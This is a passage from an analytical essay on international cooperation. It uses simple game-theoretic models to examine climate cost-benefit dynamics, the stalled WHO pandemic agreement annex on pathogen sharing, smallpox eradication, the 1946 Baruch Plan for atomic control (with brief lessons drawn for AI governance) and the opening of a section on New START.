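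Lower costs may do more to cut emissions than any treaty has. According to UNEP, solar and wind power have grown faster since 2015 than even the most optimistic forecasts, and fossil fuels have grown more slowly than expected. UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued in *With Costs Falling, Investments Rising, Renewables Are 'Rewriting the Rules' of Energy* (United Nations, 2025) that falling prices are changing countries' energy choices. Once a state's cost of cutting emissions (*c*) drops below its own benefit (*b*), it gains by cutting even if nobody else does, as the United States did with CFCs, and no longer needs a treaty to make it act.

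In the model, a treaty can lose members when the cost of cuts falls but stays above the benefit to a single country. If *c* drops from 59.5 to 2.5 while *b* stays at 1, the stable group shrinks from sixty states to three. This shouldn't be expected in the real world, where costs and benefits differ between states and each fall in cost leads more countries to gain by acting alone. But the result does mean that cheaper technology can't replace cooperation on cuts that are still somewhat too expensive for any country to make alone.

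Many emissions cuts are still expensive. Solar panels have made it cheaper to cut emissions from electricity, but they do much less for cement, long-distance flights or cattle. New clean power can also add to the energy supply without replacing fossil fuels. Emissions from fossil fuels rose by between 0.4% and 1.1% in 2025, Carbon Brief reported, and total emissions held steady only because land use, including forest clearance and fires, released less carbon. Cheap solar power abroad doesn't make a phase-out less costly for governments that depend on oil and gas exports, because the main cost to them is lost income.

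## The pandemic agreement: a shared aim and a dispute over shares

No government depends on pandemics for income the way some depend on oil and gas exports. The members of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, all want to detect dangerous outbreaks early and have vaccines soon afterwards. They adopted an agreement for this purpose in May 2025, but it can't take effect until they settle what a country should get in return for sharing a new virus.

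### Who got the COVID-19 vaccines

In January 2020 a Chinese scientist posted the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus online. The first vaccines went into production 66 days later, according to *Pathogen Sharing* (Fletcher, 2023). Researchers can design a vaccine from a sequence alone, so they didn't have to wait for a physical sample.

Rich governments ordered most of the early supply of Covid-19 vaccines before regulators had approved any, and some ordered enough to vaccinate their people several times over. Many of them also paid into COVAX, a scheme for sharing vaccines worldwide. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach its first billion until January 2022, partly because India, where its main expected supplier was based, halted most vaccine exports in spring 2021 during a severe wave of infections. By the end of 2021, around three-quarters of people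 in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries.

Governments that hoarded vaccines may have been sincere when they promised to share them, but a leader whose own hospitals are full will find it hard to send doses abroad. Countries that shared information also had reason to feel badly treated. After scientists in southern Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, many governments banned flights from the region.

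Delegates still bring up this history. In May 2026, Namibia's representative recalled people dying in developing countries "while vaccines sat unused in warehouses elsewhere", as reported in Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’*.

### Three years of talks and a missing annex

WHO's members set up a negotiating body in December 2021 and finished a text on 16 April 2025, after 13 formal rounds, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*. The last dispute was over technology transfer, specifically whether companies would have to share their manufacturing know-how. Negotiators once worked on it for more than 24 hours without a break. Greenup, Morich and colleagues (2025), in *Governing Pandemics Snapshot*, report that a footnote broke the deadlock by defining "as mutually agreed" to mean that a transfer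 has to be willing.

Slovakia then unexpectedly called for a vote at the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's members. Its prime minister claimed that the agreement violated national sovereignty. In committee, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained. Nearly 60 others were absent or had lost their vote by falling behind on their dues. The full Assembly adopted the agreement by consensus the next day, 20 May 2025.

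Negotiators had got that far by postponing the hardest part, an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing" (a pathogen is a microbe that causes disease). Under the resolution that adopted the agreement (WHO, 2025), countries can sign it only after the Assembly has adopted the annex. This protects countries that supply samples, because the others can't bring the rest of the agreement into force and leave the talks on benefits unfinished. But it also means that a dispute over one annex holds up everything else.

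### How the exchange would work

The agreement fixes the outline of the exchange. Its text, available from "The World and Japan" Database (2025), promises the sharing of pathogens and the sharing of benefits "on an equal footing". With the steps that negotiators have since discussed, the exchange would go roughly like this:

1. A country detects a dangerous pathogen, assesses the risk and notifies WHO.
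2. It makes a sample and the genetic sequence available through designated laboratories and databases.
3. Researchers and companies use them to develop tests, drugs and vaccines.
4. If the outbreak becomes a "pandemic emergency", WHO's highest level of alert, each participating manufacturer gives WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its production as it comes off the line. It donates at least 10% of production and reserves the rest of the 20% for WHO at affordable prices.
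5. WHO's system distributes these products according to risk and need, with particular attention to developing countries.

Manufacturers would also pay annual contributions. Companies made roughly 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021. If all of them had taken part, the 20% share would have given WHO access to about 2.2 billion doses, slightly more than COVAX's target for the year. WHO would also have received the doses as companies made them, without waiting behind earlier orders.

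However, the 20% applies only to manufacturers that sign a contract with WHO, and only in a pandemic emergency. For the lower alert, a "public health emergency of international concern", the annex need only include "options" for access to products. The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 was an emergency of this kind. A country could therefore share samples of a virus that is killing its people and have no guaranteed share of the vaccine, because the virus has not spread widely enough.

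An older arrangement for influenza shows that such an exchange is possible. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples around the start of 2007, after learning that a foreign company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia might not be able to afford. Four years later, WHO's members agreed on a framework under which manufacturers sign contracts promising WHO part of their vaccine production in a future flu pandemic. Morich and Strobeyko (2026), in *Governing Pandemics Snapshot*, examine that framework for lessons on standard contracts. Companies have not yet had to deliver vaccines under these contracts, because the last flu pandemic came before the framework.

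### The African and European proposals

In July 2026 the Africa Group, which negotiates for African countries, and the European Union each presented a design for the system. Cullinan (2026) describes both designs in *Pandemic Talks*, and Buder (2026) compares them in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*.

| | Africa Group: "federated model" | European Union: "hybrid model" |
|---|---|---|
| Where sequence data stay | With the country or a regional centre | In various existing databases, some of them open |
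| How a user gets access | Registers, accepts the terms and analyses the data where they are held | By different routes, some without registration |
| When a manufacturer takes on obligations | Before it gets access | Depends on the type of user and the level of emergency |
| Sharing outside the system | No other route to the data | Countries may also share elsewhere |

The proposals have more in common than the speeches suggest. Both include a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO, legally binding contracts, and permanent identifiers for tracing a sample and its sequence from one user to the next.

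The Africa Group fears that countries will give away their samples and get nothing back. Algeria, speaking for the group in November, said that a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience" would not earn the trust of those who supply the material, according to Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*. Anonymous access increases the risk, because nobody can hold a company to its obligations without knowing that it used the data. Muhoozi (2026), in *Legal experts reject WHO-proposed pathogen sharing model*, reports that legal experts raised the same objection in October. After COVID-19, it is not unreasonable to want companies to sign an agreement before they get access.

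The EU and other industrial countries fear that requiring contracts for every user from the earliest stage of research would slow it down. A university laboratory that compares virus sequences may never make a product, and a small company may not be able to afford the lawyers. Rather than sign, both might get the virus somewhere else. The fear has a basis in the COVID-19 pandemic, when vaccine developers could start at once because the sequence was open to all. *Access to pathogens*, published by the drug industry's association, IFPMA, makes a similar argument, although the association's members would also have to give up part of their production.

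The Africa Group answers that its system would be fast. In its proposal, it cites a European genomics project that it claims runs a similar system across 22 countries and answers queries in about 5 to 30 minutes. But that figure covers only the query, and a manufacturer would first have to accept a country's terms and sign a contract with WHO. Those steps could take much longer unless companies completed them before an outbreak.

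### Why each side holds out

This is a fairly pure distribution conflict. The following invented payoffs show how it differs from the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance problem.

| Outcome | Payoff to the Africa Group | Payoff to the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Federated model | 4 | 2 |
| Hybrid model | 2 | 4 |
| No annex | 1 | 1 |

Both sides prefer either model to no annex, but each does better if the other concedes. Suppose the talks have a final deadline and one side thinks there is a chance *q* that the other will concede. Conceding is worth 2. Holding out is worth 4 if the other side concedes and 1 if it doesn't, or 1 + 3*q* on average, so holding out is better if *q* is above one third. If both sides think the chance is that high, both hold out and each gets 1.

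A deadline that governments can extend makes holding out even more attractive. Suppose a side that fails this year can still accept the other's model next year, for a payoff that the delay reduces to 1.8. Holding out is then better if *q* is above about 9%. Delay also seems to do little harm as long as no pandemic begins, since nobody can see what the missing agreement would have achieved.

The terms may last for decades, which gives countries a further reason to bargain hard, as Fearon's model predicts. In November, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, urged delegates to accept a workable system and strengthen it later. Countries that expect it never to be strengthened have little reason to take that advice.

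Not everyone would accept the numbers in the table. South Africa's delegate said in May that "a hollow annex is worse than no annex", according to Free Malaysia Today's *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty*. If African governments mean this literally about the hybrid model, their payoff from it is below 1, and its rejection reflects a conflict of interest. But the statement may be a bargaining position. The overlap between the two proposals suggests that a compromise would be better for both sides than nothing, in which case the deadlock is a coordination failure.

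Each side has questioned the other's good faith. Pakistan accused some members of trying to "hollow out" the promise of equal footing. *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, called the annex "ideologically driven" and the developing countries' demands too transactional. But both sides have proposed detailed designs with binding obligations, which suggests that neither is trying to prevent a deal.

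### Samples first, vaccines later

Agreeing on the shares would not be enough, because the two sides deliver at different times. A country hands over a sample when an outbreak starts, or before anyone has fallen ill. Manufacturers owe vaccines months later, when every government wants them for its own people. By then the virus has usually spread, and any laboratory with a sample from an infected patient can sequence it, so the country that first supplied it has nothing left to withhold.

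This adds a commitment problem to the distribution conflict. Signing contracts in advance does not fully solve it, because a contract binds the company, and the government of the country where the company has its factory can still stop the shipment. In March 2021 Italy, with the EU's approval, blocked 250,000 doses that AstraZeneca was sending to Australia. The pandemic agreement does little to prevent such blocks, since its parties only "recognize the importance" of keeping emergency trade measures targeted, proportionate and temporary.

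Developing countries also want licences and know-how to make vaccines themselves, partly because a European government can't ban exports from a factory in Senegal. The prospect of future dealings, which sustained cooperation in Skyrms's example, is also weaker here because pandemics are rare. A leader who breaks a promise during one pandemic will probably be out of office before the next.

Developed countries are mistrustful too. In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, written for the Third World Network, Ramakrishnan (2026) reports that the EU worries about a country finding a dangerous pathogen and keeping quiet because it poses no active risk. Many developed countries want notification within 24 hours of identification. Other governments reply that their scientists may find a new virus in a remote animal population where it threatens nobody yet, and they want to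 assess the risk first. One delegate from a developing country said that such countries could not accept a duty to share while developed countries refused contracts and benefits at early stages. Neither side wants to be bound first, which creates an assurance problem in addition to the other two.

The agreement addresses part of this by requiring all elements of the system to start operating at the same time, so that it can't collect samples before it has rules on benefits. But countries would still have to share samples before they receive vaccines.

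### Using the right to sell as leverage

Knowledge Ecology International, an advocacy group that works on access to medicines, thinks both camps are fighting over the wrong thing. Its briefing note, *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026), argues that access to samples gives countries little leverage over manufacturers, who can often get the same pathogen or sequence elsewhere. The note adds that proving which sequence a company used may be technically impractical, and that restrictions on data hinder the scientific work that everyone needs.

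The group would instead attach the obligation to the finished product. Governments would let a manufacturer register or sell a pandemic vaccine, test or drug only if it had a binding agreement with WHO on access. The obligation would apply wherever the company got its data, so scientists could share sequences freely without weakening anyone's claim to vaccines.

Pakistan rejects the first step of this argument. Its delegate said in November that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access to it, and that countries will share quickly "when they can see what comes back". This is a fair point about the first days of an outbreak, when one country may hold the only samples, but it is weaker a month later.

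A harder problem is whether governments would carry out the threat. During a pandemic, a government is unlikely to ban the only working vaccine just because its maker has not signed a contract. The rule would have to make companies sign before the emergency, perhaps as a condition for selling their ordinary products. It would also need large markets to take part, as the ozone treaty's trade restrictions did. Still, it seems more promising than trying to control a text file, and it would address the EU's main worry about research.

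### The United States leaves

President Trump ordered the withdrawal of the United States, then WHO's largest donor, in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. Amid wider cuts in health funding, WHO lowered its proposed budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, according to WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025).

The US withdrawal did not stop the agreement and may have helped negotiators finish it. American delegates were absent from February 2025 onward, and Greenup and colleagues note that some observers thought this had made the talks more constructive. Matthew Kavanagh, a global health scholar at Georgetown University, suggested in CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* that an agreement without the United States might be the best available outcome.

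But an agreement without the United States is also worth less. Several of the most important vaccine makers are American, and although they could sign contracts with WHO, the US government would not have promised to allow them to export the doses. The United States has also signed separate memorandums with several African countries that include terms on sharing specimens and data (Patnaik 2026, in *A Closer Look*). A government that needs American health aid may have good reason to sign, but each deal may give manufacturers another source of samples, which would weaken the position of the Africa Group as a whole.

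### Another year of talks

Negotiators missed the May 2026 deadline for the annex, and the Assembly gave them until May 2027 and told them to produce binding contracts as well. Colombia has suggested voting on contentious points. The Assembly can adopt agreements by a two-thirds majority, but a vote would not make the losing side ratify the result, and the system needs both the countries that find new viruses and those that make vaccines.

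The ninth round, held from 2 to 13 November 2026, also ended without agreement. The Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Negotiators plan further rounds in January, February and March. If the Assembly adopts the annex in May 2027, 60 countries must then ratify the agreement before it enters into force. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand who co-chaired an independent panel on pandemics, estimated in May 2026 that this could be two to three years away.

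### Why smallpox was easier

WHO's members cooperated to eradicate smallpox even during the Cold War. The Soviet Union proposed eradication in 1958, and WHO began an intensive campaign in 1967. An American, D. A. Henderson, led it for its first decade, and the Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. Health workers found the last natural case in Somalia in 1977, and the Assembly declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

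Even the smallpox campaign's budget passed the World Health Assembly in 1966 with only two votes to spare. But the gains from eradication were so large that countries had little to argue about. Once the disease was gone, every country could stop vaccinating. The United States was spending about $150 million a year to protect itself from smallpox, while international donors spent only about $100 million on the whole campaign.

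The smallpox vaccine was also old, cheap and easy to make, so a dose for Bangladesh did not mean one fewer for Boston or Moscow, whereas in 2021 a dose of Covid vaccine for one country often meant one fewer for another. Smallpox was easy to find because it causes a distinctive rash and has no animal host, and health workers could check a village for themselves. The countries where it was still spreading wanted to be rid of it, and neither superpower had to give up anything that mattered in its rivalry with the other.

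## The 1946 plan to put atomic energy under international control

Unlike the smallpox campaign, international control of atomic energy would have required both superpowers to make sacrifices that affected their rivalry. In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union had started a crash programme to build its own. Each government proposed a plan to the United Nations that would leave no country with atomic weapons, but they disagreed about who had to act first.

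Scientists had pressed for international control before anyone had used the bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start talks. Bohr thought he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but Roosevelt came away wondering whether Bohr was a security risk, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the episode's lessons for later technologies. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 won the idea many more supporters. That December the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers proposed a UN Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly created it in January 1946.

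### Owning the dangerous parts

The State Department asked five consultants to work out what the United States should propose. David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency, chaired the group, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was its leading scientist. They reported in March 1946 to a committee under Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official in the department, so their work became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

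The consultants first looked for a way to make inspection work, then gave up. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, explained that producing nuclear power requires most of the same steps as making a bomb. If governments ran their own plants and only promised not to make weapons, inspectors would have to watch everything. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, questioning staff of every rank. Inspectors could also miss a factory that worked on a principle unknown to them. A government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would then have a reason to start a secret weapons programme, even if neither had wanted one. The consultants thought inspection alone would worsen this assurance problem.

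The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries could still do research and generate power under licence. Inspection would become much simpler, because a national plant capable of making bomb material would be a violation whatever its stated purpose. The plan was more practical because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, so control could start at the mine.

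The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries. If one government seized the plants on its soil, the others would know at once and would have plants of their own to fall back on. The consultants were trying to design a system that, once complete, would not depend much on good faith.

The consultants who designed the plan hoped to supply power stations with "denatured" fuel, mixed with another form of the same element so that it would not explode. Other scientists soon objected, correctly, that a determined government could get around this.

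### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, and he made several changes before he spoke to the Commission on 14 June 1946, including leaving more of the mining and refining to private companies. His speech (reprinted by Atomic Archive as *The Baruch Plan*, 1946) also put much more weight on punishment. Any country that broke the rules would face swift penalties that the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto.

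Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the fight over the veto was a mistake. They argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the only serious penalty would be war, and other countries could go to war whatever the Council decided. Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, thinks losing the veto mattered more to Moscow than that. Stalin knew that American officials were aware of the Soviet atomic project, so accepting the plan would have invited action against him that he couldn't veto. Craig slightly overstates the danger, since Baruch listed only offences against a treaty already in force. Stalin could have avoided them by declaring his project and handing it over, but he could not have kept it going in secret without running that risk.

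Baruch was also more explicit about when the United States would give up its bombs. Acheson's committee had deliberately left the date open, and noted in its covering letter that the plan did not require the country to stop making bombs at the outset. Baruch promised that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had once a system of control was in "effective operation" and the punishments were in place. According to Craig, Baruch refused to hand over any information or material until inspection was complete. But in the speech itself, Baruch offered some information during the talks and more at each stage, with the bombs to be given up last.

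### Gromyko's answer

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would start by eliminating atomic weapons. Its members would promise never to use them, stop making them, and destroy all existing ones within three months. They would also pass laws within six months to punish violations, according to a press report of the time, the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, so each government would have judged its own offenders.

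Under Gromyko's proposal, control would come later and the veto would stay. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home that evening that he had suggested one committee to arrange the exchange of scientific information, including industrial methods, and another to consider policing and sanctions. In August he said the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*.

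The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, replied to the Soviet plan by pointing out that about thirty countries had signed a 1925 protocol against gas and germ warfare, yet the major powers had kept researching these weapons and had entered the Second World War with large stocks of them (reported in *Soviet's Proposal*, Papers Past). He saw little reason to expect a bare ban on atomic bombs to achieve more.

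The table compares the two sequences and shows who would have been exposed if the other side had stopped at that point.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First | The Authority surveys uranium and thorium worldwide | States ban the making, keeping and use of atomic weapons |
| Who is exposed | The Soviet Union, which reveals its resources while the United States keeps its bombs | The United States, which stops making bombs and cannot check on anyone else |
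| Next | The Authority takes over mines and plants, and the United States shares its know-how | The United States destroys its bombs within three months |
| Who is exposed | Mainly the Soviet Union, which gives up its own programme, but the United States also loses some of its lead | The United States, which has no bombs left and no inspectors abroad |
| Last | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of those it has | Governments settle the details of control, subject to the veto |
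| Who is exposed | Neither much more than the other, if the Authority works | The United States, if the Soviet Union blocks effective controls |

The survey that the United States wanted as a first step was dangerous for the Soviet Union. American war planners had great difficulty choosing targets in the late 1940s because they knew so little about Soviet facilities, and a survey would have shown them where to look. Several American generals at the time favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, information about its uranium and about the state of its research, and that the United States wanted both before deciding whether to go ahead.

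The Soviet sequence would have left the United States without its main counterweight to the much larger Soviet army in Europe, since the Americans had demobilised quickly after the war. The Americans had fewer bombs to give up than they believed. Zaidi and Dafoe report that one military plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs, when the country had about seven. Destroying them would still not have returned the two countries to an equal position, because American scientists and engineers would have known how to make more.

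### Why neither side could promise to finish

Fearon's account of the commitment problem explains much of this deadlock. In a 1995 article on why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off, he argued that some deals fail because they would shift power between the parties. The side that a deal makes stronger has a reason to demand more or break its promises, and no higher authority can hold it to the terms. The other side expects this and refuses, even if it likes the deal as written. One of his examples is Finland, which in 1939 refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands near Leningrad, partly because it feared Stalin would use them to press for more.

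Suppose each government gets a payoff of 3 from a completed control agreement and 1 from an arms race. If one does its part and the other then stops, the first gets 0 and the second gets 4. Under the American sequence, the Soviet Union has to go first. By the time the United States is due to give up its bombs, it already has what it wanted, so it gets 3 by finishing and 4 by stopping. The Soviet government expects it to stop, so it refuses to go first, preferring an arms race worth 1 to being left exposed with 0. Under the Soviet sequence, the roles are reversed and the United States refuses for the same reason. In both cases, each government gets 1.

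Good faith would not have been enough to solve this, because the stages would have taken years and neither government could know who would be in charge in the other country by then or what they would want. If the first mover thinks there is a chance *r* that the other will finish, going first is worth 3*r*, so it beats an arms race if *r* is above one third. If exposure is worth −12, as in the earlier example of a state that disarms alone, *r* has to be above about 87%. According to Craig, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought even a 99% guarantee that the other side would not cheat was not good enough. In this example, a government would turn down those odds only if it rated exposure at −197 or worse.

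Both governments had in effect admitted that they could not bind themselves. Acheson's committee wrote that the American government would decide when to stop making bombs under its constitutional processes and in view of the world situation, and Baruch made his offer subject to those processes too. A future Senate or president could therefore have halted the transfer. In the chapter on the transition in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants wrote that the United States would be in a "favorable position" if the plan collapsed at any point. This was meant to reassure Americans, but it also meant that their government would lose little by stopping partway. Zaidi and Dafoe call the early survey a "hidden U.S. veto" for this reason. They attribute the survey to Baruch, but the consultants had already made raw materials the Authority's first task.

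Stalin had no legislature or court that could hold him to a promise and no free press that might expose a breach, so other governments could rely on Soviet compliance only as long as he found it useful.

Negotiators sometimes get around a commitment problem by breaking a deal into small steps, so that neither side risks much at once. That was the purpose of the stages in the American plan, but some of what the two countries had to exchange was hard to divide. Once a country has shown foreign officials where its uranium and laboratories are, it can't take the information back if the next step never happens. Monitoring close enough to satisfy Washington would therefore have looked like a serious threat in Moscow, even if it was phased in slowly.

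The two sides could also have tried to act at the same time. In 1948 the Soviet Union proposed that a ban and a control treaty take effect together. But the proposal would have left nations in charge of their own plants and offered only periodic inspection, which Lilienthal's group had already rejected as inadequate.

### The vote and the Soviet bomb

The Soviet position softened a little in the autumn of 1946. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the delegation, warned in October that his country appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov asked Stalin for permission to propose special inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed. The historian David Holloway describes these cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

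On 30 December 1946 the Commission approved the essentials of Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union said it abstained because the plan did not prohibit the bomb, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US government history. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which could also veto it in the Security Council, so it went no further. Talks continued without much hope until 1949.

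The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, surprising most American officials. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually predicted that the Soviets would need about twenty years to build one. He was counting partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's best uranium ore, which he didn't mention when he gave his estimates. Two leading science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that another country could catch up in about four years.

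Groves's error made the lack of a deal look much better to Washington than it was. An official who expected a monopoly until the 1960s had little reason to trade it away. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union followed within a few years. The two countries' combined stockpile grew from more than 100 warheads in 1949 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

### Did either side mean it?

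Historians largely agree that by the second half of 1946 the talks had little chance of success, but they disagree more about whether the talks could ever have succeeded and about who was sincere.

American officials differed in their commitment to international control. Zaidi and Dafoe found every sign that Lilienthal's group believed its plan could work. Truman was interested enough to have a proposal drawn up, but he lost interest by mid-1946 as he came to see Soviet policy as aggressive. Baruch and his advisers thought they had offered as much as American security allowed, and they preferred no deal to a more generous one. Craig argues that the White House had already shelved international control and put Baruch forward so that Moscow would take the blame. Some historians have called the plan a propaganda ploy. The evidence fits at least as well with the view that Washington would probably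 have gone along for some time if Stalin had accepted, though it made no great effort to find terms he could accept.

The case against Stalin is stronger. He had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and he strongly opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Craig thinks he would never have agreed to the American plan. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't either. Holloway reads the November cables as an attempt to present a respectable alternative and deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, had drawn much the same conclusion in June. In *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, he called Gromyko's proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" and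 thought it obscured the real issue of inspection.

Nobody offered Stalin a plan under which the United States would disarm early, so we can't infer from his refusal of Baruch's terms that he would have refused any terms. If he did prefer his own bomb to any system of control, the plan failed because the two countries' interests conflicted, and an offer of earlier American disarmament would not have produced an agreement.

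Espionage made matters worse, though historians dispute by how much. Soviet agents had stolen secrets from the American bomb project during the war, and this became public in February 1946, a month before the consultants finished their report. Public and official support for international control dropped. Craig regards the discovery as decisive because it showed American leaders how the Soviet Union might secretly finish a bomb while the United States was handing over its own. Gregg Herken, whose history Zaidi and Dafoe rely on most, thinks it had less effect on American policy towards the Soviet Union. The discovery clearly weakened Truman's support for civilian control of atomic energy at home. The Soviets had their own reasons for mistrust, since the Americans had kept the whole project from them when they were wartime allies.

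On 1 July 1946, seventeen days after Baruch's speech, the US Navy and Army exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of old warships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They exploded a second one underwater later that month. A writer in *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, argued that the first test had destroyed any belief that the Americans were serious about atomic disarmament. The timing was bad, but the services had planned the tests months earlier, largely because the navy wanted to show that ships still had a place in atomic war. The tests probably had little effect on the Soviet decision, since Gromyko had presented his counter-proposal twelve days before the first explosion.

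### How the bomb became hard to give up

The superpowers had only a short time in which they might have given up the bomb easily. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, uses this history to explain how a technology that endangers everyone can become permanent. When the bomb was new, leaders disagreed about whether it threatened all of humanity. By the time more of them thought it did, they had built their defences around it. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a new technology is easiest to control when people know least about its dangers, and by the time they understand them, too much depends on it.

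This happened quickly in the United States, which sent most of its soldiers home after the war and relied on atomic bombs to deter a Soviet attack on Western Europe. Giving up the bomb would then have meant rebuilding a large army or leaving its allies exposed. After the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, those allies also had a stake in the arrangement.

The article also describes how nuclear weapons spread risk over time. Many people believe they make major wars less frequent, but such a war would do far more damage. If the chance of a nuclear war is 1% a year, a leader who serves four years faces a risk of about 4%, and may reasonably decide that disarmament is more dangerous. Each leader can make the same calculation and pass the danger on to the next, but over a century the risk is about 63%.

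Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, adds a psychological explanation, that nuclear-armed states have made the weapons part of their identity and security routines, so disarming would threaten their sense of who they are. This is hard to test, because governments that keep the weapons for this reason behave much like those that keep them out of fear.

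"Locked in" is also too strong if it means governments can never reverse course. South Africa dismantled its small arsenal around 1990, and the world's stock of warheads has fallen by more than four-fifths since its peak in 1986. But South Africa had no nuclear-armed rival, and the countries that made the largest cuts kept more than enough weapons to destroy one another.

### Lessons for other technologies

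Zaidi and Dafoe studied these events partly to learn how governments might control advanced AI. They were most surprised by how far the idea got. A government with a monopoly on the most powerful weapon seriously discussed handing it to an international agency, and hard-headed officials supported the proposal, at least for a while. They suggest looking for such support among officials who are about to leave office and have less to lose, such as Secretary of War Henry Stimson, who argued for cooperation just before he retired in 1945. They also warn about secrecy. Groves could win arguments by telling his opponents that they hadn't seen the evidence, so his twenty-year estimate went largely unchallenged.

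They think the plan faced so many obstacles that better procedures would not have saved it, and that only very different circumstances could have, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or a less bitter conflict over Europe. As they acknowledge, this is a single case, so it can't show how often attempts of this kind fail. Craig takes it as evidence that states will disarm completely only under a world government, but one failed negotiation is weak support for such a broad conclusion.

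The comparison with AI is also imperfect in several ways. Governments paid for and controlled early atomic research, while private companies build most AI, which already earns money across the economy. Zaidi and Dafoe thought AI would be harder to monitor than bombs and reactors. They also noted that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can survive an attack and strike back, but they saw no similar limit to the usefulness of more capable AI. That would make the commitment problem worse, because the side that stopped last could keep gaining. In 2021 they described AI as much more open than atomic science had been, but this is less true now that the leading companies keep the details of their strongest models secret.

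In 1946 it was unusually hard to agree on the order of steps because the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union didn't, so there was no first step they could take together. Zaidi and Dafoe think the two powers might have reached a bargain more easily if they had been roughly equal in both nuclear and conventional arms, since each could then have given up the same things at the same time.

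## Missiles and germs: what rivals could check and what they could not

By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in long-range nuclear weapons, and the two countries began to limit them by treaty. They were still enemies, and neither could safely force the other to comply. Yet the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, according to *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit.

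Treaties were only one cause of the cuts. Both countries also retired old weapons they no longer wanted, and in 1991 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through matching announcements, without a treaty or inspections. The treaties mostly limited missiles, bombers and the warheads mounted on them. Still, the two rivals voluntarily made very deep cuts over several decades.

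The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went much further on paper by banning a whole class of weapons. But it has no system for checking whether members comply, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ weapons programme after signing it.

### How New START counted warheads

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in 2010. It covered strategic weapons, broadly those with the range to strike the other country's homeland. Each side could have up to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers, whether or not they were in use. The launcher limit kept either side from storing hundreds of spares that it could quickly load.

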